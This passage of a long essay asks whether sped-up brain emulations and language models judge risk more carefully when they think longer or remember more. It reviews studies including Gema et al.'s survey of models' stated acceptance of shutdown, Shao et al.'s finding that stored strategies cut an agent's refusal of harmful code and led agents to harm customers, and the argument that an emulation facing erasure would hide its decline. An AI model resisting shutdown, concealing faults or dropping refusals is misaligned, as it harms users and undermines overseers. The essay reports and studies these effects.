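| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 88% |
| 2,000 | almost zero | 99% |

A short memory can also make a mind too cautious. The tenth of minds that recall a disaster among their last ten trials will think that disasters happen at least ten times as often as they do. If a disaster cost only $50, the job would be profitable, but these minds would still give it up. A longer memory brings all the minds' estimates closer to the true rate, so it makes a mind more cautious only if that mind had underestimated the danger.

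A better memory also helps only a mind that has lived through enough trials. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the choices people make when risks are described to them and when they learn them from experience, though some difference remained when the samples were accurate. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) tested four possible causes, including memory. Only seeing too few rare events had a significant effect on its own.

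People in these experiments mostly underestimated a danger because they had not encountered it, and a better memory would not change that. A doctor who perfectly remembered 500 vaccinations would still have a 96 per cent chance of never having seen a seizure. A mind also cannot remember a disaster that would have destroyed it.

### The hot stove effect

Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* introduces the problem of too much caution with a cat that, having jumped on a hot stove, will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) showed that a learner can become too cautious simply by repeating whatever has worked. If an option starts badly through bad luck, the learner avoids it and never finds out that it was better than it seemed, but if it starts well through good luck, the learner keeps choosing it and soon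 finds out that it was worse.

Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works through a case in which the learner tries the option again even after poor payoffs. The option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of one. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if those two payoffs averaged more than zero, but only once more otherwise. On average, the ten new payoffs bring an estimate of +1 down to 1/6, while the single new payoff brings an estimate of −1 up only to −2/3. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59 per cent of learners think the option loses money. By the same calculation, if the unlucky learners never tried again, the average would be −0.24.

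These learners remember every payoff and average them correctly, so a better memory would not help them. Denrell also considers ideal Bayesian learners, who follow probability theory and give small samples less weight. Their estimates would be right on average, but most would still underestimate the option, because a few large overestimates would balance many small underestimates.

Forgetting can help. Denrell and March found that learners who recall past results less reliably are more willing to try risky and new options, because an early failure no longer puts them off. But they also go back to options that are bad. Whether perfect recall makes a mind sensibly careful or needlessly timid therefore depends on whether its first failure with an option was typical of that option.

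An emulation with ordinary forgetting might try a failed option again after ten subjective years, which at k = 1,000 is less than four calendar days. One that never forgot might never try it again. If engineers fixed the fault that caused the failure the following month, the first emulation might have retried too early to benefit, and the second would learn of the repair only if somebody told it.

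People do not always stay away from something that has hurt them. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert report two experiments, with options whose payoffs shifted over time, in which the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, but the difference was evidently too small to drive most of them away from the risky option. Perhaps people go back to an option when they suspect it has changed.

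### Living through a crash

Americans who lived through the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding the stock market. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested whether such experiences affect financial risk-taking, using household surveys from 1960 to 2007. They calculated the market returns over each household head's lifetime and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent and distant years. People who had lived through worse returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. If they did own shares, they put a smaller part of their money into them.

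Bad years for shares put people off shares but not off bonds, and the effect remained after Malmendier and Nagel allowed for age, income, wealth and the year of the survey. Their estimates implied that the 2008 crash, in which American shares lost about 36 per cent after inflation, would lower stock-market participation among 30-year-olds by about six percentage points, from roughly 20 per cent, and among 60-year-olds by about three.

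For someone aged 30 in 2009, the year 2008 made up 6.7 per cent of the experience that affected risk-taking, about twice what it would be if all thirty years counted equally. By the time that person is 60, the weight of 2008 should have fallen to 1.7 per cent, almost exactly an equal share.

Anyone can look up more than a century of share prices, so a person who relies mainly on the years since her own birth ignores most of the record. This is not a very good way to be careful. If the years she has lived through were good, her memory will make her bolder.

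Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, found effects in both directions in a simulated market. Their 200 participants divided money between a savings account and a fund that followed real Spanish share prices. One group invested through an early crash, and a second joined after it. Two more groups joined later and saw the earlier prices only on a graph, which included the crash for one group but not the other. The researchers compared how all four groups invested over the same final 73 months.

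| How people learned about the market | Money in shares, crash included | Money in shares, crash left out |
|---|---|---|
| By investing through it | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| From a graph | 37.1% | 38.1% |

The difference between those who had invested through the crash and those who had missed it could have been due to chance. A second experiment turned the prices upside down, so that the crash became a boom. People who had invested through the boom put 24.8 per cent into shares, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who had missed it, a difference too large to put down to chance. Seeing the boom on a graph again made little difference.

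Other experiments suggest that experiencing a crash makes people somewhat more careful. In *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference* (2018), people who had experienced one held about 6 per cent less of their assets in shares. In *What makes depression babies different* (2024), Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig found that people took less risk after experiencing a crash than after learning about it from a graph. But the researchers did not detect a change in what people expected from the market or in their general taste for risk, so it is unclear why the experience made people take less risk.

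Malmendier and Hamilton (2024), in *New Lessons from Behavioral Economics*, suggest that hunger, stress and failing markets physically rewired the brains of people who grew up in the Depression. If so, an emulation of such a person would have the same wiring, and might still fear shares even if its memories of the 1930s were deleted.

### Working memory, patience and risk

A larger working memory might make a mind more careful by letting it consider more of a choice's consequences at once. In *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting*, Shamosh and colleagues (2008) tested 103 adults and found that those with better working memory tended to be more patient about money. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010) measured mental ability more broadly in about 1,000 German adults and found that those with higher scores were more patient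 but also more willing to take risks. Both traits can follow from careful judgement, since turning down a good bet is also a mistake.

Experiments that occupy people's working memory are harder to interpret. Hinson, Jameson and Whitney (2003), in *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory*, reported that people became more impatient when they had to remember other material while choosing. Franco-Watkins and colleagues (2006) replied in *Does Working Memory Load Lead to Greater Impulsivity?* that the extra task had made choices more random, which can look like impatience. Suppose someone picks the later, larger reward 80 per cent of the time. If distraction makes her choose at random half the time, she will pick it only 65 per cent of the time, even though her preferences have not changed.

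Training studies are a better test, because they try to change working memory itself. Bickel, Yi and colleagues (2011), in *Remember the Future*, studied only 27 people, all in treatment for stimulant addiction. Those who received working-memory training discounted delayed rewards less afterwards, while a comparison group did not change. Rass and colleagues (2015) tried a similar programme with 56 patients taking methadone for opioid addiction. Training improved scores on some memory tests but had no significant effect on discounting, whether the rewards were real or hypothetical. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed studies of working-memory training and found no convincing evidence that it improves abilities much different from the tasks people practise.

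These trainees were still ordinary people with slightly better scores, so we can learn little from the studies about a mind that could hold forty chunks instead of four. Such a mind might at least gather more evidence. Hertwig and colleagues mention that their students may have stopped after about seven presses of each button because they could keep only about seven results in mind. If a doubled working memory led them to press each button fourteen times, their chance of missing a 10 per cent outcome would fall from 48 to 23 per cent. But for a 1 per cent outcome it would fall only from 93 to 87 per cent, so they would still usually miss a rare disaster.

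### People who remember almost everything

A few people with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. They are the nearest human example of near-total recall, but they still form false memories. Patihis and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, tested 20 of them. They were as likely as other people to "remember" words that had been missing from a list, and to report having seen footage of a plane crash when no such footage existed. When the researchers gave them misleading information about a series of photographs, they formed more false memories than the comparison group.

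Near-total recall could therefore make a person more confident without making her safer. Someone who is right about thousands of dates has good reason to trust her memory, and may not check it when it is wrong. It is less clear whether such people take fewer risks. LePort and colleagues (2012) found that eleven people with this kind of memory scored higher than others on a questionnaire about obsessive tendencies. Obsessive checking can be a harmful form of caution, but the group was very small, and an obsessive interest in their own past might have caused their good memory.

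The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a different kind of exceptional memory in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). His subject, the newspaper reporter Solomon Shereshevsky, could repeat long lists and tables years after seeing them, mainly by turning each item into a vivid image. He had trouble with faces because each change of expression made a face look new to him. He once memorised rows of numbers that ran 1, 2, 3, 4, then 2, 3, 4, 5, and so on, without noticing the pattern.

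A mind like Shereshevsky's could remember every accident at a factory and fail to see that they all happened during the night shift. But he was only one man, and his difficulties may have come from his unusual mental imagery more than from how much he remembered. An emulation that remembered more in the ordinary way might not have the same trouble.

### Why forgetting can be useful

Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, argue that memory exists to help animals make good decisions, and that some forgetting helps too. Forgetting details helps an animal generalise, because most details of an event will never recur. Remembering too many can lead to what statisticians call overfitting, which means treating chance details of past cases as rules.

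Overfitting can make a mind too timid or too bold. Suppose an emulation remembers that a pump failed on a rainy Tuesday, with a new operator and a worn seal. If it treats every detail as relevant, it may worry needlessly about new operators and rainy Tuesdays. It may also trust another pump with a worn seal because the weather is dry. A mind that had forgotten everything except the seal would do better.

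A mind that forgets would have to forget the right things, but it often cannot know in advance which details will matter. A mind with plenty of storage could keep all the details and learn a simple rule from them, as an engineer writes a one-page summary and keeps the files. Richards and Frankland's argument is therefore a reason for such a mind to summarise its memories, but not necessarily to lose them.

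They also argue that forgetting removes outdated information. The best rate of forgetting for this purpose depends on how fast the world changes. If knowledge about local suppliers becomes useless after ten calendar years, an emulation at k = 1,000 should keep it for 10,000 subjective years. A copied brain that forgot at its usual subjective rate would lose most of it within days of calendar time, while it was still accurate. What it learned about other fast minds might go out of date at the usual subjective rate, so no single rate of forgetting would suit both kinds of knowledge.

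### Few events and long rehearsal

If a colleague at ordinary speed inspects a plant once a week, an emulation running 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) waits 19 subjective years between inspections. After ten inspections, it will have had nearly two subjective centuries to think about the results.

An emulation might count one tank reading as several by analysing it in different ways, and recalling an event can have a similar effect. *Repeated postevent questioning can lead to elevated levels of eyewitness confidence* (Shaw and McClure, 1996) reports that witnesses grew more confident in answers they repeated over several weeks, although the answers did not become more accurate. A fast mind could repeat its own account thousands of times before an outsider could question it.

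An emulation could underestimate a risk by counting its memories of an event as new events. Laplace's rule of succession, which suits someone who starts with no idea of the odds, estimates the chance of failure as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2). After ten safe inspections, that is 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. If the emulation goes over each inspection 50 times and counts each memory as a new inspection, it gets 1/502, or 0.2 per cent. If the true risk is 1 per cent, this miscounting makes the emulation too bold when it would otherwise have been too careful.

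Suppose instead that one of the ten inspections found a dangerous fault. Counting each inspection once gives an estimated risk of 2/12, or 17 per cent. But people tend to dwell on bad events. If the emulation goes over the fault 50 times and each safe inspection only five times, its estimate rises to 51/97, or 53 per cent. Rehearsal can therefore make the emulation more or less cautious, because it exaggerates whatever the first few events seemed to show, and with so few events they may well have been unusual.

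The crash studies cannot show whether a bad year's influence fades because people live through more of life or only as new annual returns arrive, since in people the two always happen together. For an emulation at k = 1,000, the influence would mostly disappear after 30 subjective years (11 calendar days) in the first case, and after 30 calendar years (30,000 subjective years) in the second.

### When records would correct the error

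A searchable record would let a fast mind check that it had made only ten inspections. Records can also recover things that a mind saw but ignored. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes how people who attend to only some features of a situation can develop a lasting error like the hot stove effect. Someone who replayed a recording of the pump room might notice the worn seal for the first time.

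Even a perfect memory contains only what the mind experienced. An emulation that avoided a supplier after one bad delivery will remember that delivery perfectly but know nothing about the hundred good ones that went to other customers. It needs those customers' results to correct its mistaken view of the supplier.

The emulation's estimate depends on how it combines those results. In Denrell's example, most learners end up underrating the option, so the average of their final opinions is −0.14, however many learners there are. If the emulation instead pools all the payoffs they received and takes the average, the answer approaches the true value of zero as the group grows, because the lucky learners tried the option more often and their later payoffs correct the average. Shared records can therefore remove the hot stove effect if they contain raw results, but a collection of everyone's recommendations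 would preserve it.

A mind can also use its records to find precedents for what it already wants to do. Suppose an archive holds records of 1,000 jobs similar to a proposed one, and ten of them ended in disaster. An emulation that wants to go ahead can search for jobs that went well and find 990. A nervous one can search for disasters and spend a subjective month studying the ten it finds. Both will have found true and relevant cases, and both may feel they have done their research. They would do better to decide which cases are relevant before searching, and then count all of those cases, whatever their outcome.

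Even an accurate count might not change what a mind does. People who saw the Spanish crash on a graph invested almost exactly as if it had not happened. But *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022) reports two laboratory studies that separated the way people receive information from the information itself, and people's choices did respond to how strongly a sample supported one option over another. A record that gave the number of cases as well as the failure rate might therefore influence a mind more than a graph would.

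A large, representative record of outcomes, whether remembered or looked up, is the kind of memory most likely to make a mind reasonably cautious about rare dangers. An emulation choosing a lining for a chemical tank would learn more from the failure rate of 10,000 linings than from remembering every detail of the three it had bought before. A mind that perfectly recalls its own early failures tends to be too cautious, unless something prompts it to try again. A larger working memory and vivid recall of particular days have no clear effect on caution.

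## Do AI systems act more carefully when they think longer or remember more?

Nobody can give an emulation an extra subjective year or a larger memory and see whether it chooses a better tank lining, but researchers can run roughly similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before answering. Researchers can lengthen or shorten that working, and can add or remove records of past tasks.

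These experiments do not assume that a language model is a mind, and language models do not work like copied brains. A model's "thinking" means its written reasoning, and its "confidence" means the confidence stated in its output. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Running faster and reasoning longer

As the invariance argument implies, a language model on faster hardware gives the same answers sooner, apart from random variation in how it picks tokens. The extra speed matters only if there is a deadline or if what the user asked about changes while the model is working.

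An AI system's hardware speed corresponds to k for an emulation, and the number of tokens it generates corresponds to the emulation's number of steps of thought. A faster emulation could use its extra time to take more steps, or it could take the usual number and finish early. Experiments on reasoning length are therefore relevant to the first case.

An agent may also be wrong about how much time its thinking takes. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simple programs that learn by trial and error, not with language models. An agent saw each task's deadline and difficulty, then chose one of five modes of deliberation, which took between 0.2 and 5 seconds. On a medium-difficulty task, the fastest mode had a 15 per cent chance of success and the slowest 81 per cent. The agent gained 4 points for succeeding and lost 2 for failing or missing the deadline.

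Researchers trained some agents in a world where deliberation took time and others in a world where it was instantaneous, then tested each agent in both. Each task stood alone in one version of the experiment, while in another, agents did ten tasks in a row, so time spent on one left less for the next.

| Tasks | Thinking took time in training | Thinking took time in the test | Average score | Successes | Missed deadlines | Use of slowest mode |
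|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 46.7% | 0% | 21.2% |
| One | No | Yes | −1.03 | 16.1% | 79.0% | 93.6% |
| One | No | No | 2.54 | 75.6% | 0% | 93.5% |
| One | Yes | No | 0.77 | 46.1% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Ten | Yes | Yes | 10.07 | 50.1% | 3.7% | 15.8% |
| Ten | No | Yes | −14.98 | 8.4% | 88.9% | 83.9% |
| Ten | No | No | 25.63 | 76.0% | 0% | 96.5% |
| Ten | Yes | No | 21.54 | 69.2% | 0% | 55.0% |

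Agents that had learned to treat thinking as instantaneous used the slowest thinking mode for nearly everything, and they missed most deadlines once thinking took time. On hardware twenty times faster, this habit would not have made them miss deadlines on single tasks, because the slowest mode would take 0.25 seconds and the shortest deadline was 0.3 seconds.

A newly sped-up emulation would have the opposite problem. It would have formed its habits when thinking took time, and now thinking would take almost none. The most similar agents are those trained when thinking took time and tested when it took none. On single tasks they kept choosing quick modes and succeeded 46 per cent of the time, when 76 per cent was possible. They did much better on chains of ten tasks, because thinking no longer used up the time before later deadlines and they had learned to choose slower modes when they had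 time to spare. An emulation that noticed how much time it had left might adjust in the same way. But each result comes from a single training run, and a person, unlike these agents, could also reflect on her new situation.

Language models can also learn to fit their reasoning to a limit. Li and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, hard mathematics problems with budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. When told to stay under 1,000, it wrote about 7,600 and almost never gave a correct answer within the limit. They then trained it by rewarding correct answers that stayed within the budget. After training, it averaged 421 tokens on the 1,000-token budget and gave a correct answer within the limit 73 per cent of the time. With a budget of 8,000, it used about 1,400.

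The researchers also simulated an office assistant that received emails while it worked on a long document. The assistant missed 31 per cent of the emails' deadlines when it could interrupt its work as emails arrived, and 53 per cent when it had to finish its current piece of work first. Faster hardware would help in the second case, because the assistant would finish each piece of work sooner.

### Knowing how much time has passed

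To plan around an outside deadline, a system needs to know roughly how long its own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* with four families of models on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. When two tasks had misleading labels, so that the one that sounded more complex was not the slower one, GPT-5 picked the right order 18 per cent of the time, well below chance. Estimates made after the work was finished were too high or too low by about a factor of ten.

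These models have read a great deal about how long tasks take people, which may be why their estimates look human. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model that knew its own speed could in theory work out the elapsed time from the number of tokens it had written. This method would not work while the model waited for a user's next message, because it writes nothing then. It would also fail if somebody moved the model to faster hardware without telling it. In practice, according to *ChronoState* (2026), agents that ignore the time between messages may rely on stale information or repeat a lookup when the old answer is still good.

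An emulation would at least feel the wait between messages, but its sense of how much time had passed in the outside world would be wrong by a factor of k. A clock would correct this if the emulation remembered to check it, and the same is true of a language model with access to one.

### Does longer reasoning remove errors?

Longer reasoning generally helps language models with difficult problems. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that it did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests, then designed tasks on which it might. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning.

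Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their actual grades largely corrected this. Without those examples, the extra reasoning gave the model more chances to settle on a plausible theory but no new facts to test it against.

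Gema and colleagues asked models to do more or less reasoning. Separately, they collected five answers to the same question and compared the longer ones with the shorter ones. On logic puzzles, all the models did worse in their longer answers, but asking for more reasoning had mixed effects. A model may give a long answer because it is already struggling, just as a chess player may move slowly because the position is hard. Asking for more reasoning is therefore the better test of what extra thinking does.

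More thinking can also change how sure a model is. *Don't Think Twice!* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to guess how confident experts were in 300 statements from climate reports, with the confidence labels removed. The overconfidence of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 6 per cent to 21 per cent as its reasoning budget grew from zero to 384 tokens. The model guessed 41.7 per cent of the labels correctly without reasoning and 45.0 per cent with a little, but only 35.7 per cent with a budget of 768 tokens. At the maximum of 24,576 tokens, its accuracy returned to 41.7 per cent.

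When the model could search the web, it got 88.3 per cent right. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than length of reasoning. That may well be true, but this result is weak support for it. The published reports print the label straight after each statement, so the model could have found the answer by searching.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. The models may also have become surer of their right answers, which this result doesn't cover.

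Other studies found that doubt can grow as reasoning goes on. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models matched their confidence to their accuracy better than comparable models without reasoning, and that the match improved as they reasoned. Forcing them to reason for longer did not reliably improve it further. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains of reasoning were less often correct, but that models, especially DeepSeek-R1, also stated less confidence after them. Perhaps a model picks up signs of difficulty when it reasons at length because a problem is hard, but repeats itself when it is only using up a token budget. If people are similar, an emulation would gain more from stopping when it ran out of new considerations than from using all the subjective time it had.

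### Abstaining, gambling and cooperating

Declining to answer when a question lacks essential information is a simple form of caution. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at this than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with 83 people on answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. The people recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the models, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, although the first quarter of it was usually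 enough to identify what was missing.

Training can fix much of this. When Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded several small models for stopping once they had established whether information was missing, abstention improved by 14.7 per cent on average and the models' reasoning became 44 per cent shorter. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise describes a method that made models abstain more often while using 30 to 50 per cent fewer tokens on unanswerable questions. The fault probably came more from training on problems that nearly always had an answer than from the length of the reasoning.

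Reasoning models also gamble differently from conversational models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, regardless of order or wording, which swayed conversational models much more. Conversational models also chose quite differently when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of the odds, while reasoning models' choices changed only moderately.

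This made the reasoning models more consistent, but not more cautious. Someone who considers only average payoffs would bet her house on a coin toss if winning paid slightly more than the house was worth. The study also compared types of model rather than lengths of reasoning, and training in mathematics seemed to account for most of the difference between the types.

Gema and colleagues varied how much models reasoned before answering whether they would mind being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer accepting it 60 per cent of the time with little reasoning and 47 per cent with a lot. OpenAI's o3 went from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. Results on most of their other safety questions were flat or erratic. These were multiple-choice answers, so we cannot tell from them what the models would do.

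The largest effects appeared in games of cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a game in which four players each decide whether to put their money into a shared pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a selfish player keeps her money, but everyone gains if everyone contributes. It also used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar conflict between self-interest and cooperation.

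| Models compared | Contributed to the pot, without and with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% |

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by taking advantage of their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

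The Claude comparison comes closest to changing only the amount of reasoning, and Claude's behaviour barely changed. But GPT-4o's behaviour did change when Li and Shirado had it work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed only 33 per cent of the time. The content of the steps may have mattered as much as their number, since in one five-step trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Keeping one's money can also be careful, because it protects a player from those who contribute nothing.

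These games show that thinking longer is different from running slowly. On average, o1 took 26 seconds to respond and GPT-4o took less than two. Hardware fourteen times faster would cut o1's response time to GPT-4o's without making o1 any more generous.

Most of these comparisons are weak evidence about emulations, because the models differed in training, and speeding up an emulation does not retrain it. The experiments that changed only how much a single model reasoned are more relevant. In those, extra reasoning made some models more confident, more distractible or less generous, and left others much the same. An emulation given more steps to think might therefore become more or less careful, depending on whose brain it copied and what it used the steps for.

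### Agents that store past experience

A language model does not learn from its work unless somebody retrains it, but developers can give it a file of past tasks. For each new task, the software finds similar ones in the file and adds them to the model's instructions. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested four policies for what to store. One of their agents answered questions about hospital records, one predicted how a car should drive and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 examples.

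| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital questions right | Driving predictions that succeeded | Network attacks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose results matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. If a stored task closely resembled the new one, an agent tended to produce a similar result, including any mistake. It then stored the new mistake, which could mislead it on later tasks. The best policy prevented much of this, but it relied on knowing the correct answers, which Xiong and colleagues had but an agent at work often would not.

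Some agents also store general lessons drawn from their experience. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that whether these lessons helped depended heavily on the model. On simulated household tasks, ExpeL, a design that stores such lessons, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70 to 88 per cent but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29 to 7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues argue that deleting a faulty lesson may not get rid of the error, because the agent has already acted on the lesson and may draw it again when it reviews the records of those actions. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since it is an association between earlier and later lessons. They propose instead keeping only the records of what happened, writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. With this method, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 55 per cent of the household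 tasks, compared with 43 per cent when it stored lessons and 42 per cent when it used the raw records directly. This was usually the best method they tested, though not for every model and task.

Memory can also weaken restraint. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of software repairs and store the strategies it found useful. With those strategies in its instructions, the agent's refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, without any retraining. The strategies were presumably all about completing tasks, since software repairs offer few occasions to refuse.

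Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which some easy action had earned good feedback. Several leading models then repeated that action in more than 60 per cent of cases, against the interests of the customer or the business. A service agent might offer refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose reassuring advice had been praised told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers chose the histories to be misleading, so the figure does not measure how often agents would go wrong in ordinary use.

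An emulation's own memories would not work like text added to a model's instructions, but at high speed it would forget much of what happened only days ago by the calendar and might come to depend on its notes. It would then be rather like these agents, acting on old notes and writing new ones about the results. Checking each record against the correct answer before keeping it helped the agents most. When that answer has to come from the outside world, an emulation at k = 1,000 that revised its notes once every subjective day could make hundreds of revisions before the first answer arrived.

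## What would subjective centuries do to an emulated person's judgement?

An emulation at k = 1,000 that works on a project for one calendar year experiences a thousand years. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years. Someone copied at 40 would pass 122 after 30 calendar days, or after 43 minutes at k = 1,000,000. For most of the project, the emulation would be making decisions with a mind older than any ever observed.

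### Would an old mind become inflexible?

In 1994, Hanson guessed that emulations might go mad or stop learning after hundreds or thousands of subjective years, but he gave no cause. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that brains, like other complex systems, lose flexibility as they adapt to particular surroundings, so within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. At a speedup of k = 1,000, three subjective centuries take 110 calendar days.

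An inflexible mind can still judge well while its job stays the same. An inspector with two centuries' experience of steel tanks might be superb at inspecting them but dangerous when the plant switches to plastic ones. High speed helps a little. Hanson expects emulations slower than k = 1,000 to see their jobs change before their careers end, which suggests that faster ones could often retire before their jobs change. But the activities of other fast minds might also change a fast emulation's work.

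The emulation might not admit that it was declining. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks an emulation too inflexible to earn a living would be erased, whether or not it chose to be. That would give it a strong motive to hide the problem.

Hanson bases his prediction partly on a comparison with software, which he thinks becomes harder to adapt as it ages. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that some old software has become more flexible. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux for one kind of personal computer, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson replies by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, which people can change without disturbing the rest. He thinks Linux has lasted because its architecture suited a stable problem. When a problem needs a different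 architecture, programmers usually have to start again.

In a brain, it is hard to tell adding content from reorganising what is already there. A person who learns Portuguese at 60 seems to be adding content, but a physicist who has thought in terms of solid particles for three centuries may have to reorganise a great deal to accept quantum mechanics.

Max Planck remarked that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die. A commenter on *Why Does Software Rot?* attributes this to ageing and self-interest rather than rot. Older scientists have less energy, worse sleep and weaker short-term memory, and a new theory makes their expertise less valuable. An emulation might avoid the physical decline, because its simulated cells need not age. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Branwen suggests that an emulation could therefore earn twelve doctorates. But an emulation that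 had spent three centuries working on a theory would have even more reason than a human professor to defend it.

### How people change with age

Studies of ageing in people cannot separate the effects of experience from those of an ageing body, but they do show that older people are not simply more careful.

*Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* compares the gambles of people of different ages. When people could win money but not lose it, each age group took fewer risks than the next younger one. The correlation with age was −0.103, so age accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation between people. Older people also earned slightly less on these gambles because they took fewer risks. When people could only lose money, age made no detectable difference. When they could either win or lose, older people took very slightly more risks (a correlation of 0.024).

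People become steadily less willing to gamble for gains as they age, as the researchers would expect if the cause were the brain's gradual loss of dopamine. If that is the cause, an emulation whose simulated dopamine system stayed the same might remain just as willing to take such gambles for centuries.

Age also affects risk-taking differently in different tasks. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites several studies in which older people were less tolerant of risk, but also a review of 29 studies by Mata and colleagues that found no single pattern. Older people took fewer risks than younger ones in the balloon game but more in the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players have to learn from their wins and losses which decks of cards to avoid. Mata and colleagues concluded that the effect of age depends particularly on how much learning a task requires. An emulation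 that had become slow to learn might therefore be careful in familiar work but reckless in a new situation, where it had not yet learned which risks were bad.

Personality also affects judgement, and Hanson expects older emulations to be more conscientious, agreeable and open than young ones, and less neurotic. These are four of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality; the fifth is extraversion. Conscientious people tend to be organised, reliable and careful.

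The evidence supports some of this. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* describes two very large studies of people who took a personality test online. In both, people were more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic at older ages, up to about 60 or 65. Openness fell with age in one study and rose in the other. Studies with more traditional recruitment have consistently found that openness falls, which fits Hanson's prediction of inflexibility better than his prediction of openness.

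Even conscientiousness does not rise with age in every group. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and found that all five traits fell slightly on average.

People also seem to underestimate how much character changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated the Big Five personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. But in eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, average changes in the Big Five were about as large as changes in life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often larger. Someone who hired an emulation for its character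 might make the same mistake and wait too long before checking whether that character had changed.

### Value drift

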